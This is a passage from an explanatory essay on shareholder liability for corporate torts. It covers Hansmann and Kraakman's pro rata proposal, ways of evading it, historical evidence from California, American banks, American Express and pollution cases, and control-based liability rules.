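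If many dangerous businesses passed to owners who cannot be made to pay, those owners might still take too little care and buy too little insurance. The businesses would also have less capable managers, since the best person to run a chemical plant is unlikely to be the one whose finances best shield them from liability. The businesses would carry too much debt, and their owners would bear risks that thousands of shareholders could have spread. Hansmann and Kraakman think owners would take more care than they do under limited liability, which gives every owner easier ways to avoid paying. They concede that the problems with management, debt and risk would probably be worse.

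They doubt, however, that there are enough high rollers to matter in most industries. A high roller needs five traits:

1. She is rich enough, alone or with a few partners, to put up the money that lenders require before they will finance the rest.
2. She has little wealth outside the business, and certainly not enough to cover the harm it might do.
3. She accepts a substantial chance of personal bankruptcy.
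4. She can run the business competently, or choose and supervise people who can.
5. She does not find it too distasteful to put most of her wealth into a business set up to leave its accidents to other people.

The first two traits conflict in businesses that need specialised equipment. Suppose a chemical plant cost $1 billion to build, but its parts would fetch only $300 million if a lender seized and sold them. A lender that relied on this collateral would not lend much more than $300 million, so the high roller would need about $700 million of her own money and almost no other assets. Few people are in that position. A group of richer investors could not buy the plant through an empty holding company instead, because the rule would pass the liability on to them.

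Businesses with equipment that is easy to resell are more exposed. Hansmann and Kraakman give oil tankers, trucks carrying toxic chemicals, and hotels as examples. A bank will lend most of the price of a tanker because another shipping company would buy it. Hansmann and Kraakman argue that the same feature makes these businesses easier to regulate directly, because an inspector can apply one set of safety rules to standard equipment. That argument seems more convincing for a ship's hull than for whether its crew is competent and rested.

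Courts could also treat the high roller's debt as shares, which would make her lenders liable. A few such decisions might be enough to make banks refuse to finance her. But a lender who cannot tell a high roller from an ordinary borrower with modest savings might turn both away, or charge both more.

Owners of small private companies can more simply put their own wealth out of reach. They can transfer a house to a relative, give the company's shares to a trust for their children, or save through a pension, which American courts at the time protected from tort judgments. Hansmann and Kraakman expect this to be less of a problem than it might seem, because banks often require such owners to guarantee the company's loans, and an owner who has given everything away cannot offer a useful guarantee. The law also already limits transfers made to escape creditors, and Hansmann and Kraakman would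 reconsider the protection of pensions if people abused it.

### Selling an oil company's tankers one by one

Hansmann and Kraakman worry more that large companies might sell their hazardous work in pieces to many high rollers. In their example, an oil company sells each of its 100 tankers to a different person and then hires all the buyers to carry its oil. Drug companies might likewise let small firms develop new medicines and sell them at first, then buy only the ones that prove safe.

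A similar practice had already begun under limited liability. In 1990 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that an international oil company had transferred title to some of its oil at sea to a company controlled by Marc Rich, a fugitive trader living in Switzerland. A Texas oilman, Kyle McAlister, was offering American refiners a similar service for at least 20 cents a barrel. He would own the oil until it reached the refinery, and planned to sell his American property and move his family to Switzerland to keep his assets away from American courts. A refiner would pay him at least $200,000 to take the risk on a cargo of a million barrels.

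A company will sell its tankers only if it saves more in liability than it loses in efficiency. Suppose each tanker is worth $50 million and has a 0.1% chance each year of a spill that does $2 billion of harm. A large oil company that pays in full expects to pay $2 million a year for each ship. An owner with no other assets expects to lose only $50,000 a year, the value of the ship multiplied by the chance of a spill. Selling the ship therefore saves $1.95 million a year. Even if giving each ship a separate owner adds $1.2 million a year per ship in management and finance costs, the sale is still worthwhile, at the victims' expense.

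Compulsory insurance could prevent the sale without covering the whole harm. If the law required $1 billion of cover for every tanker, the separate owner would pay a premium of at least $1 million, and the saving would fall to $950,000. This is less than the extra $1.2 million, so the oil company would keep its ships and remain liable for the full $2 billion. Regulators would need only a rough estimate of the harm, as long as they required enough insurance to make the sale unprofitable, and they would need the requirement only in industries where such sales were common. They could also apply it to every ship that entered American waters, whoever owned it.

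Alternatively, the law could make companies that produce, own or are due to receive the oil jointly and severally liable for a spill. The oil company would then gain nothing by selling its ships, as long as it or another company with enough money was still connected with the cargo. Of the proposed blocks, these two seem the most reliable, because a court would not have to decide why anyone had bought or sold anything. But they suit a business whose dangers are well known and whose equipment is easy to count. It would be harder to decide how much insurance to require from a small firm testing a new drug.

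Some sales might even be efficient. Hansmann and Kraakman suggest that oil companies may own tankers partly because a subsidiary can borrow easily with its parent's backing, and the debt protects the parent's money from victims' claims. If unlimited liability led such companies to sell tankers to independent owners who could run them equally well, the sales would undo a distortion caused by limited liability.

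### Taxes, and evasion under limited liability

Grundfest supported the general argument with cases in which investors had used financial markets to get around regulation. In one, Japan required insurance companies to make their annual payments out of current income, so the companies bought shares that were about to pay dividends. Hansmann and Kraakman answered that regulators could have counted only the dividends on shares that an insurer had held for at least six months. Grundfest replied that the insurers would then have switched to investments with higher yields, and Hansmann and Kraakman responded that regulators commonly restrict those as well. The exchange suggests that regulators can often find an obvious remedy for an obvious evasion, but that they usually need more than one.

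Hansmann and Kraakman are more hopeful, based on the history of the American corporate income tax. Companies can deduct the interest they pay to lenders but not the dividends they pay to shareholders, so in principle they could avoid the tax by replacing all their shares with debt. Many have borrowed more for this reason, but after most of a century, companies still paid large dividends and the tax still raised a great deal of money. Hansmann and Kraakman argue that unlimited liability should be harder to avoid than the tax, because each dollar of debt that replaces a dollar of shares reduces the tax but only concentrates the liability on the remaining shareholders.

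Grundfest replied that companies can keep their shares and need only find shareholders who will not pay. Hansmann and Kraakman accept that this is the main point in dispute. The tax is good evidence that companies value ordinary shares too highly to give them up, which weakens the threat from convertible bonds. It is weak evidence about foreign shareholders, because the government collects the tax from the company and doesn't need to find its owners.

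The blocks also need to be judged against current practice, in which owners can escape most liability by forming a subsidiary. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, Shell announced plans to have independent contractors carry its crude oil. Hansmann and Kraakman cite research by Ringleb and Wiggins, who found that small firms were formed at an unusually high rate in hazardous industries between 1967 and 1980. Ringleb and Wiggins concluded that tort liability may be a poor way to control such industries, while Hansmann and Kraakman concluded that limited liability may be a poor rule. Ringleb and Wiggins do not report how many of these firms were subsidiaries. That number matters because the pro rata rule would reach a subsidiary's parent but would recover little from an independent owner with few assets.

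Hansmann and Kraakman expect evasion to become rarer under their rule, but more wasteful where it still occurs, because selling a fleet or replacing a company's shareholders costs far more than forming a subsidiary. Neither they nor Grundfest estimated how much money investors beyond the reach of American courts would put into dangerous companies, or how large a discount those investors would want. Without those figures, it is unclear whether the 60% rule would be a minor precaution or would have to govern the ownership of whole industries.

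Grundfest's argument is weakest where a parent company owns the dangerous business, because the parent cannot sell its shares in that business to a stranger abroad and still run it. In the Union Carbicide example, even if all the parent's shareholders lived abroad and refused to pay, the victims would collect about $5 billion under the pro rata rule, compared with $20 million under limited liability.

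## Evidence from companies without full limited liability

The arguments so far rest mostly on theory and invented examples, but several groups of investors have owned businesses without full limited liability.

| Investors | Rule lasted until | What an owner could owe | Claims that mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of English joint stock companies | 1855 | Any unpaid debts, with no cap | Loans and supplies |
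| Shareholders of California companies | 1929–1931 | A pro rata part of every debt, with no cap | Loans and supplies |
| Shareholders of American national banks | 1935 | The par value of their shares a second time | Deposits |
| Shareholders of American Express | 1965 | A pro rata part of every debt, with no cap | Traveller's cheques |
| Investors in Ontario's income trusts | 2004 | Unclear, possibly with no cap | Hypothetical accidents |

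Only the Canadian investors worried mainly about accidents. The other cases provide less evidence about tort victims than about whether shares can trade and whether owners take less risk.

### English industry before 1855

British businesses could not get limited liability simply by registering until 1855, and the law was not settled until 1857. *Don't Leave Home Without It* (Weinstein 2005) points out that most of the main advances of the industrial revolution had already happened by then. Steel mills and nearly all of Manchester's textile industry were partnerships with unlimited liability, and investors often traded interests in them publicly. Railways, canals and public utilities did have limited liability, which was written into the acts of Parliament they needed anyway to buy land from unwilling owners.

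An act of 1844 gives some idea of what other businesses wanted more than limited liability. It required large partnerships to register, file audited accounts twice a year and let the public inspect their lists of shareholders. In return, a company could sue in its own name, outlive its members and own property that the members' personal creditors could not seize. The members remained liable for its debts, and Gladstone, who drafted the act, did not press strongly for limited liability.

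Firms were also slow to adopt limited liability once it was available, which *Limited Liability and the Development of Capital Markets* counts among the facts that the traditional view does not explain. *The Origins of Limited Liability* (Vuillemey 2023) uses share prices and capital flows from the period to argue that the demand for limited liability came from investors rather than from firms short of money. Investors wanted a safe place to store wealth, and limited liability meant they no longer had to worry about who the other shareholders were. Pro rata liability would also have removed that worry, though not the risk of an assessment.

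The English record shows that large-scale industry is possible without limited liability. It doesn't show how much faster industry might have grown with limited liability, because the law changed during a period of rapid technological change. A cotton mill with a few dozen partners is also a poor model for a company with a million small shareholders.

### California's pro rata rule

California offers the closest precedent for Hansmann and Kraakman's rule. Its constitutions of 1849 and 1879 made shareholders liable pro rata for all company debts, whether from contracts or torts. Shareholders of out-of-state companies that did business in California were also liable.

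In practice, California's rule was clumsier than Hansmann and Kraakman's 1991 proposal. Weinstein (2000), in *Limited Liability in California*, explains that a creditor could sue shareholders without first trying to collect from the company, and that a shareholder who paid could not recover the money from the company. Creditors had to sue each shareholder separately, and each shareholder could dispute the facts of the original claim again. Under the 1991 proposal, that defence would be left to the company.

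Shareholders could also escape the liability more easily. Creditors could waive it by contract, and it lapsed three years after the company took on the obligation. If the three years ran from the exposure, a worker who developed cancer ten years after breathing dangerous dust would have had no claim against the shareholders.

In the Copper King cases of 1905 and 1906, English courts refused to apply the rule to an English shareholder of an English company that did business in California. Grundfest raised this problem with foreign owners almost ninety years later.

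In November 1928 California's voters approved an amendment that opened the way to limited liability for any company with "Limited" or "Ltd." at the end of its name. The necessary laws took effect in August 1929, and a new corporate code extended limited liability generally in August 1931. If investors had feared the old rule, California shares should have risen as the reform advanced. Weinstein tested this with monthly returns from 1926 to 1935, using the model

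return = α + β × market return + δ × California + κ × event month + μ × (California × event month).

"California" equals 1 for a company incorporated there and 0 for any other. "Event month" equals 1 in the twelve months when the reform advanced. The estimate of μ, the extra return on California shares in those months, was 0.002, or 0.2%, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The test could have missed a real effect. Only six companies on the New York Stock Exchange were incorporated in California, all oil companies or utilities, and Weinstein compared them with eight similar companies from elsewhere. California had debated the reform for years, so investors may have expected each step. The effect might also be small. In the earlier example, a company with a 0.1% chance of a $10 billion accident has shares worth $999 under limited liability and $990 under the pro rata rule.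 Six companies would be too few to detect a difference of less than 1%, especially if it was spread over a year of events.

The companies' own behaviour is at least as informative. Of the six, only Southern California Edison added "Limited" to its name, although this required only a change to the by-laws. The possibility never appears in Pacific Lighting's board minutes, even though the board used another company-law amendment from the same ballot. Across the state, there were 0.58 name changes for every new company in the first year of the new law, compared with 0.60 over the previous three years. These figures include private companies, whose owners were the most likely to be sued.

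Part of the explanation may be that creditors hardly used the rule against investors in large companies. Weinstein found no example of a creditor trying to collect from the shareholders of a publicly traded California company. A search for class actions in tort against California companies between 1900 and 1928 also turned up nothing. Nobody mentioned torts in the debate over the reform. The reform's main supporters seem to have been corporate lawyers. A committee of the State Bar said that the old rule kept outside capital away and drove companies to incorporate in other states, but it commissioned no study of either claim.

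A later comparison by Bargeron and Lehn, whose draft is excerpted in *La relevancia de la responsabilidad limitada* (2012), found larger effects. While the rule was in force, shares in comparable companies from other states changed hands more than five times as often as shares in California companies. The California companies also held safer assets. When the stock market crashed in October 1929, their shares lost 12% relative to their expected returns, compared with 3% for the others. A crash makes insolvency more likely, so the difference suggests that investors did think their personal wealth was at risk.

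The gap in trading is the best historical evidence against Hansmann and Kraakman's prediction that the pro rata rule would leave the stock market largely undisturbed. The gap may overstate the rule's effect, since many California companies were small and traded on local exchanges, and Weinstein found their shares illiquid. California's rule also applied to every debt, so any heavily indebted company exposed its shareholders to liability in a recession. A rule limited to torts would matter only for companies that might cause great harm.

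### American Express and the salad oil claims

American Express was probably the last large publicly traded American company with unlimited liability. *The Market for Shares of Companies with Unlimited Liability* (Grossman 1995) documents the trading in its shares, whose price moved only about half as much as the market during the 1950s. In the autumn of 1963, 25 investment companies owned 6.3% of the shares, according to a newspaper report that Weinstein cites. So professional investors were willing to hold shares that could, in principle, cost them more than they had paid.

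A few weeks later they had reason to think about that risk. An American Express subsidiary had guaranteed that tanks in Bayonne, New Jersey, held about 850 million pounds of vegetable oil belonging to the trader Anthony DeAngelis, but most of it was water. American Express's share price fell from $60 to $30 within days. By the end of December, reported claims totaled perhaps $150 million, while all the company's shares were worth about $162 million. Later estimates of the claims were higher.

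American Express argued that only the subsidiary, which had started with $100,000 in capital, was liable, but it settled for $60 million, or $32 million after tax. The company could afford this without calling on its shareholders, so the episode doesn't show whether anyone could have collected from them. Faced with a serious threat of an assessment, some funds sold their shares at the end of 1963, but others bought more.

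The company became a corporation with limited liability in June 1965. Weinstein found little effect on the value of the shares. A few steps towards incorporation coincided with unusual price movements, both up and down. The shares became less risky, moving less with the market and fluctuating less for other reasons. Finance theory predicts that risk can fall without the share price rising. Limited liability removes shareholders' worst outcomes, but creditors charge for the extra risk they bear, so the shares need not be worth more.

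That reasoning depends on creditors who can charge for risk, but most of American Express's debts were traveller's cheques and money orders, whose holders could not. The company had kept its old form because it gave the directors secrecy and spared them shareholder elections, so the form's survival does not mean that investors liked unlimited liability. American Express also did not return to the stock market for new capital, so the case is good evidence about trading in existing shares but not about raising money.

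### Canadian income trusts

Canadian evidence, by contrast, suggests that the risk of personal liability can make it harder to raise money. Before the provinces changed the law, investors in an income trust faced a theoretical risk of personal liability if someone sued the trust. Advisor.ca's *Ontario limits trust investors liability* gives the hypothetical examples of an environmental disaster at an energy trust and the collapse of a building owned by a property trust. Some analysts thought the risk was minimal, but Benefits Canada reported that it kept many pension funds out of the market.

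As described earlier, the trusts raised more outside money and invested more after the change, and institutions bought more of them. Koskinen, Nguyen and Pandes (2020) regard these effects as a lower bound on the importance of limited liability, because investors had already considered the risk remote. That is reasonable if investors respond in proportion to the risk. But a pension fund may have a policy against any investment with open-ended liability, however unlikely a claim is. In that case, much of the effect came from removing a legal uncertainty, and removing a larger risk would not have had a proportionally larger effect.

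A statute that fixed each investor's part of the damages might therefore deter fewer funds than the old Canadian law did, though it would still deter some. Hansmann and Kraakman would want investment to fall in businesses that do more harm than good, but the Canadian results do not distinguish such businesses from trusts that posed no unusual danger.

### Double liability and risk at American banks

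American banks provide the largest body of evidence on whether liability makes owners more careful. By the early 1850s about half the states imposed double liability on bank shareholders, and shareholders of national banks had it until 1935. If a bank failed and could not repay its depositors, the owner of a share with a par value of $100 lost the share and could owe up to another $100.

The collection procedure resembled the one Hansmann and Kraakman propose. Once the authorities had established that a bank was insolvent and still owed money, a shareholder's only defence was that she did not own the shares. Macey and Miller (1992), in *Double Liability of Bank Shareholders*, concluded that the system worked reasonably well and recovered significant sums. Carney puts the share of assessments collected at 50.8%, so about half the money went uncollected even though the amounts were capped,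 the procedure was settled and many shareholders lived near the bank.

Bodenhorn (2015), in *Double Liability at Early American Banks*, found that double liability had little effect on how easily bank shares traded, in contrast to the gap in California, and was associated with more concentrated shareholdings. Hansmann and Kraakman expected unlimited liability to lead to fewer large stakes in risky companies. Bodenhorn's finding is not directly comparable with that prediction, because double liability caps shareholders' losses and so makes a large stake much less risky.

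Several studies compare the risks that banks took under different rules:

- Esty (1998), in *The Impact of Contingent Liability on Commercial Bank Risk Taking*, compared state and national banks of the early twentieth century. Banks under stricter liability had less volatile shares and held fewer risky assets. They were also less likely to add risky assets as their net worth fell, which is when owners with limited liability have least to lose.
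- Richard Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, compared states with different rules and found that double liability went with less risk in ordinary times, but not during widespread financial distress.
- Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, in *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, compared about 4,200 state banks of similar size in neighbouring states during the Great Depression. Banks with limited liability got into distress at a rate 29% higher than those whose shareholders owed more.

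The last two studies reach different conclusions about crises. One reason to give the Depression study more weight is that it compares similar banks on either side of a state border, which removes more of the differences in local economies. States with double liability may also have supervised their banks better. Aldunate and colleagues checked for other differences in regulation, but no comparison between states can entirely rule this out.

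*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compares bankers who worked under the same banking law in New England between 1867 and 1880. New marital property laws had protected a wife's wealth from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change. Two bankers in the same town could therefore have different amounts at stake, depending on when they married.

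Banks run by men who had married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their capital, broke lending rules more often and were more likely to renew bad loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effect was strongest where the wife was rich, as expected if the protection of her wealth was the cause. Lower liability did not noticeably increase investment in the surrounding counties.

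This is strong evidence that personal liability changes how decision-makers behave. It is weaker evidence about passive shareholders, who can influence a bank only by selling their shares, voting or complaining. The comparisons between states cover shareholders generally, but many of those banks were small, and their directors often owned much of the stock.

### Pollution after *Bestfoods*

Unlike tort victims, bank depositors choose the company that might fail to pay them, so the most relevant evidence on torts comes from pollution. The 1980 federal Superfund law requires companies to pay to clean up hazardous waste. Federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for its subsidiary's waste, and some held parents liable fairly readily. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court adopted a narrower rule, under which a parent pays only if a court pierces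 the corporate veil or if the parent itself operated the polluting facility.

The decision gave parent companies better protection in the parts of the country where courts had been strict, and changed little elsewhere. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compares toxic emissions from subsidiaries' plants in both areas before and after the ruling. Where parents gained protection, emissions rose by 5% to 9%. The plants there invested less in equipment that reduces pollution, and did not seem to be producing more. A subsidiary's response depended partly on how close it was to insolvency.

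As Shavell's model predicts, parent companies cut spending on care when they had less to lose. The study also concerns the relationship between parent and subsidiary, which Hansmann and Kraakman expected their rule to affect most. It does not show that the parent's shareholders would behave the same way, because they cannot give orders to the parent as it can to its subsidiary.

The effect, a modest increase of 5% to 9%, is harder to interpret because *Bestfoods* made only a limited change to parent companies' liability. Parents had some protection before the decision, and a parent that ran the plant itself remained liable afterwards. Permits and inspections also limited how much any plant could emit.

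Hansmann and Kraakman cited the formation of small firms as a sign of evasion. Ringleb and Wiggins studied it in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990) by comparing industries with different levels of long-term danger to workers. They estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the United States by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980. This explanation is consistent with the timing, since courts were then expanding liability for slow-developing diseases.

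This evidence is weaker than Akey and Appel's. The new safety and environmental rules of the 1970s often burdened small firms less, which could also have encouraged their growth in hazardous industries. The number of firms is also not a measure of how many people they injured. A small firm might have been as careful as the large company's division it replaced, though it would have had less money to pay its victims.

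### How much harm goes unpaid

Even if limited liability makes companies less careful, the total effect could be small. Simkovic argues that it is large, relying mainly on the work of the accountant Ralph Estes, who estimated that American business imposed $2.6 trillion of costs on other people in 1994. That is about $4.3 trillion in 2017 dollars, or more than a fifth of the country's output.

The estimate covers all the external costs of business, including businesses whose owners have unlimited liability. The largest item, $1.2 trillion, is for monopolies, price-fixing and deceptive advertising. Simkovic concedes that monopoly pricing may stretch the idea of an external cost. Deaths from workplace cancer account for another $275 billion and the health effects of air pollution for $226 billion.

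A company can cause such harm while far from insolvent. The law may permit the pollution, victims may be unable to prove what made them ill, or the costs of suing may exceed what they would win. Making shareholders liable for excess damages would not help in these cases, because no judgment would go unpaid. Estes's total is therefore neither an estimate of the harm that limited liability causes nor an upper limit on the harm that the pro rata rule could prevent in a future catastrophe.

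Simkovic also gives a lower total of about $900 billion in 2017 dollars, for cigarettes, unsafe vehicles, workplace injuries and workplace cancer. Both totals include the same $274.7 billion for workplace cancer, so the lower one isn't an independent check on the higher one.

Schley (2020), in *Is Owning Stock an Abnormally Dangerous Activity?*, takes the opposite view and calls limited liability "a phantom problem". Schley argues that if companies often left victims unpaid, there would be many examples, but there are few. Lenders, insurers and directors all want the company to stay solvent, so they also protect possible victims. Schley also relies on the California evidence, arguing that if limited liability let shareholders shift costs onto victims, share prices should have risen when California adopted it.

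The California evidence cannot support that conclusion. Nobody there was bringing the mass tort claims that could ruin a large company, so limited liability had few such costs to shift. Weinstein warns in the draft that this limits what we can infer from the study about the effect of a similar change today, and Simkovic makes the same point.

Lenders also protect victims only up to a point. Suppose investors have put $50 million into a company as shares and $50 million as loans. Simkovic notes that the shareholders care about the first $50 million of losses and the lenders about the next $50 million, but neither cares about losses beyond that. A lender will object to a plan that might cost $80 million, but it has no more reason to object to a possible $10 billion loss than to an equally likely $100 million loss.

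It is still fair to ask where the victims are. Many were harmed by asbestos, but that is one industry, and low settlements may hide others. A proper estimate would compare the full harm with what victims received, count only cases in which the company's limited assets or insurance caused the shortfall, and include future disasters weighted by their probability. Neither Simkovic nor Schley offers one. The available figures do not show that uncompensated harm amounts to a fifth of national output, or that the problem does not exist.

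### From bank failures and pollution to catastrophes

The evidence on banks is the most extensive, but double liability had a cap. Suppose the shares of the $1 billion company in the earlier examples also have a par value of $1 billion. Double liability then puts another $1 billion at stake, against possible harm of $10 billion:

| Rule | Most the shareholders can lose | Saving from the $20 million measure |
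|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | $1 billion | $5 million |
| Double liability, 50.8% collected | About $1.5 billion | About $7.5 million |
| Double liability, fully collected | $2 billion | $10 million |
| Pro rata liability, fully collected | $10 billion | $50 million |

These shareholders would therefore not have installed the measure even under a rule that made banks noticeably safer. They would have installed it under the pro rata rule, but only if victims could collect assessments several times larger than any bank shareholder faced. The old collection rate is an uncertain guide to whether victims could, because they would have more reason to pursue larger assessments, but shareholders would have more difficulty paying them and more reason to resist.

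Bank failures were also common enough for shareholders to know someone who had paid an assessment, but a catastrophic tort may happen once in a generation or never. Investors who have never seen one may underestimate the risk, and the share price will then not give managers the signal that Hansmann and Kraakman expect. Investors may also overestimate the risk, since some Canadian pension funds apparently stayed away from one that analysts considered minimal.

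Pollution is a limited guide to rare accidents because it is continuous. A plant emits something every day, managers can measure it, and the cost of cleaning it up is fairly predictable. Akey and Appel could detect a change of a few per cent because they had yearly figures for many plants. Rare accidents do not provide such data. If 100 plants each have a 1% chance of an accident every year, they will have about 20 accidents in twenty years, and a rule that halves the risk will prevent about 10. If the chance is 0.01%, the rule reduces the expected number from 0.2 to 0.1, and nobody could tell from the accident record whether it had worked.

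Researchers can still observe precautions. Akey and Appel found lower spending on pollution controls, and a similar study of dangerous plants could examine safety equipment, staffing, insurance and the money that parent companies leave in their subsidiaries. These would respond to a change in liability long before any effect on accidents appeared, but the study would also have to show that the precautions reduce the risk of the worst accidents, not just frequent small ones.

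## Liability for controlling owners, and compulsory insurance

The pollution evidence concerns parent companies, which can order a subsidiary to spend money on safety. Small shareholders cannot give such orders, and several proposals would leave them with limited liability. Under those proposals, only controllers, the people or companies that direct a business through shares or otherwise, would be liable for the excess damages.

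### When courts already make owners pay

American courts sometimes hold owners liable by piercing the corporate veil. Under the usual test, as Verstein (2024) describes it in *Incorporating Responsibility*, a victim must show that the owner dominated the company so completely that it had no real separate existence, and that treating the two as separate would be unjust. A careful owner can usually defeat the first part by keeping proper accounts, recording meetings and making clear which company each manager is acting for.

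A New York taxi severely injured a pedestrian, John Walkovszky. The taxi was part of a fleet of twenty, owned by ten companies that paid out their income to investors and kept almost nothing. In a well-known 1966 case, the court refused to let Walkovszky collect from the main shareholder, because the law lets people form a company specifically to escape personal liability.

Courts could change this without legislation. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Corporate executives should have more personal liability for a company’s actions* says legislation is unlikely in Canada and proposes that courts create a narrow exception to limited liability for controllers. Millon, in *Piercing the Corporate Veil, Financial Responsibility, and the Limits of Limited Liability*, argues that limited liability should not protect shareholders who failed to insure against injuries to outsiders, a rule that would probably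 have helped Walkovszky.

The main argument against broader veil piercing is that the doctrine is already vague and expensive to litigate. The law professor Stephen Bainbridge called the doctrine "rare, unprincipled, and arbitrary" and wanted to abolish it. Hansmann and Kraakman object instead that broader veil piercing is unlimited liability under a more reassuring name, and that it still leaves courts to decide which shareholders should pay and how much.

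### Shareholders who could control the company

Mendelson (2002), in *A Control-Based Approach to Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, proposes that any shareholder with the "capacity to control" a company be liable for all damages that the company cannot pay. If several shareholders had that capacity, victims could collect the whole sum from any of them, and whoever paid could recover part of it from the others.

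Mendelson argues that the pro rata rule deters controllers too little, because they often get more out of a company than their shareholding alone would give them. Suppose a founder owns 15% of the $1 billion company from the earlier examples, but special shares give her 60% of the votes. She also has $3 billion in other assets. The company can build a plant that earns $30 million before accident costs and has a 1% chance of doing $10 billion of harm, so the expected net loss to society is $70 million. An overpriced supply contract would send half of the $30 million to another business that the founder owns.

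She would then receive $15 million from the contract and $2.25 million as her part of what remains. Under the pro rata rule, her part of the expected harm is $15 million, so she expects to gain about $2 million and wants the plant built. If she owed all the excess damages, an accident would cost her the $3 billion as well as her shares, and she would expect to lose about $14 million by building the plant.

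A majority shareholder would always have the capacity to control. Below 50%, courts would look at who held the other shares, who chose the directors and who had made the major decisions. Mendelson notes that the American Law Institute, which publishes summaries of the law, presumes control above 25% of the votes, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission has referred to a widespread belief that 20% is usually enough in a company with many small owners. A pension fund with 8% that once decided the election of a director would not qualify, because it could not consistently control the company. But an owner who could control the company and chose to stay passive would still be liable.

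Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy in 1995 because of claims over its silicone breast implants. Under Mendelson's rule, its parents, Dow Chemical and Corning, would each have been liable for everything it could not pay. Each parent owned half of Dow Corning, all its directors were current or former officers or directors of the parents, and for decades Dow Chemical did the research on whether silicone was toxic. Courts would not pierce the veil to reach the parents, although Dow Chemical alone was worth $8 billion to $9 billion. The parents did contribute to a fund for victims, in return for protection from further suits. Critics disputed the science behind the claims, but Mendelson, like Hansmann and Kraakman, would correct flaws in tort law directly rather than limit shareholders' liability to offset them.

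Schwarcz (2014), in *The Governance Structure of Shadow Banking*, argues that investors in small financial firms outside the traditional banking system are often also the managers, so limited liability protects the people who choose the risks.

### Whoever actually controlled the business

LoPucki builds on this proposal but would hold liable whoever actually controlled the business, whether or not she owned shares. A lender or customer that ran a company through its contracts would be liable under LoPucki's rule but not under Mendelson's. Mendelson favours liability for whoever could control the company when the harm occurs, whereas LoPucki would hold liable whoever controlled it at the time of the wrongful act. Suppose managers ignore a design fault in 2020, the controller sells her shares in 2025, and the plant explodes in 2030. The buyer would be liable under Mendelson's rule and the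 seller under LoPucki's.

Either rule makes collection much simpler. Victims could usually sue the company and its controller together and try to collect one large debt, instead of pursuing the 100,000 shareholders in the Union Carbide example.

A controller may still live in a country whose courts will not enforce the judgment, the problem Grundfest raised about shareholders generally. LoPucki's proposed federal statute would require controllers anywhere in the world to accept the jurisdiction of American courts before their companies could do business in the United States. An American court would then decide the claim. A controller who relied on foreign law to avoid paying could no longer do business in the United States, and the American government could impose diplomatic sanctions on the state protecting her.

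The strength of this threat depends on the value of the business the controller would lose. An owner with $20 billion of American operations has good reason to pay a $9 billion judgment. If her only American business was the one that failed, she would lose little by being excluded and might prefer to keep her money and stay away.

The government would also need to know who the controllers are. A company's register may name only another company, which belongs to a third. Tax Justice Network's *Rethinking limited liability* (2021) links liability reform to public information about beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. It proposes denying limited liability at least to entities that merely hold assets. In the United States, a controller who hid behind such entities could avoid giving consent until someone traced the business to her.

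### Three companies

Suppose three companies each have $1 billion in assets and cause $10 billion of harm:

- The first is a wholly owned subsidiary. Its parent has another $5 billion, and only small investors own the parent.
- The second is the founder's company. Apart from her, it has only small shareholders.
- The third has no controller, and its largest shareholder is an index fund with 7%.

The table shows how much of the $9 billion in excess damages victims would collect if small shareholders, including the fund, paid half of what they owed (first column) or nothing (second column). Half is close to the old collection rate for bank shareholders.

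| Company | Pro rata rule, small shareholders pay half | Pro rata rule, small shareholders pay nothing | Mendelson's rule | LoPucki's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly owned subsidiary | $7 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion, if the parent actually controlled it |
| Founder-controlled company | About $5.2 billion | About $1.4 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Company with no controller | $4.5 billion | $0 | $0 | $0 |

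The rules mostly give the same result for a subsidiary. More can be collected under the pro rata rule only because it also makes the parent's shareholders liable. A parent that left its subsidiary entirely alone might escape liability under LoPucki's rule, but few parents would do this with a dangerous business they wanted to keep.

The founder would owe far more under a control rule than under the pro rata rule, but her fortune is smaller than what thousands of other shareholders could pay together. The pro rata rule recovers more if victims can collect more than about 22% of what the other shareholders owe. Many founders have most of their wealth in their own company's shares, which would be worthless after the accident. If this founder had only $100 million in other assets, a control rule would recover only that amount.

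At the third company, nobody would owe anything unless a court found that someone controlled it without owning many shares. (Whether its executives should pay as managers is a separate question.) Mendelson cites an estimate that about half of publicly traded American companies have a controlling owner, so the rule would not cover the other half. She responds that managers without a controlling owner fear for their jobs and avoid big risks. But this fear gives them no reason to limit the size of a disaster that would bankrupt the company anyway. In Verstein's example, a company worth $500 million gains nothing by spending $1 million to cut the damage a possible leak would cause from $10 billion to $1 billion.

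### A founder who is too careful

A controller who bears all the excess damages but owns only some of the shares may want too much safety. An accident would cost the founder $3 billion plus her shares, worth $150 million, so halving the 1% chance of one would reduce her expected losses by about $16 million. She pays only 15% of the company's spending, so she would approve a measure costing up to $105 million, even though it prevents only $50 million of expected harm. She might also veto a useful project for the same reason.

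Mendelson expects insurance to solve this. Insuring the $9 billion would cost the company $90 million if the insurer charged only for expected losses. The founder would bear $13.5 million of that but avoid an expected loss of $30 million outside the company, so she would want the company to buy the insurance. If the insurer also cut the premium for safer plants, the measure would save the company $50 million in all, and she would approve it only if it cost less than that. But she would remain too cautious about a risk that nobody will insure. Mendelson concedes this and treats its importance as an open empirical question. This excess caution is small for a parent that owns nearly all of its subsidiary.

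### Giving up control

An owner could avoid the liability by giving up control, but control is valuable. Mendelson reports that buyers often pay 30% to 40% above the market price for it. The founder's shares are worth about $149 million at the market price, so by this measure control is worth $45 million to $60 million to her. The liability costs her $30 million on average, so she would keep control if she were indifferent to risk. She might give it up if the chance of an accident were above 2%, or if she feared losing her whole fortune.

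Delaware has recently relaxed its constraints on controllers of public companies. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026), in *Controllers Unbound*, expect this to make control more valuable and predict that more companies will have controllers as a result. A rule that makes controlling owners liable would then cover more companies, and those owners would have more reason to keep control.

Some owners might increase their holdings instead. Once a shareholder is liable for everything, buying more shares doesn't increase what she may owe. The rule therefore encourages shareholders either to own a large part of the company or to stay well below the level that gives control.

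### Selling 5% of a subsidiary

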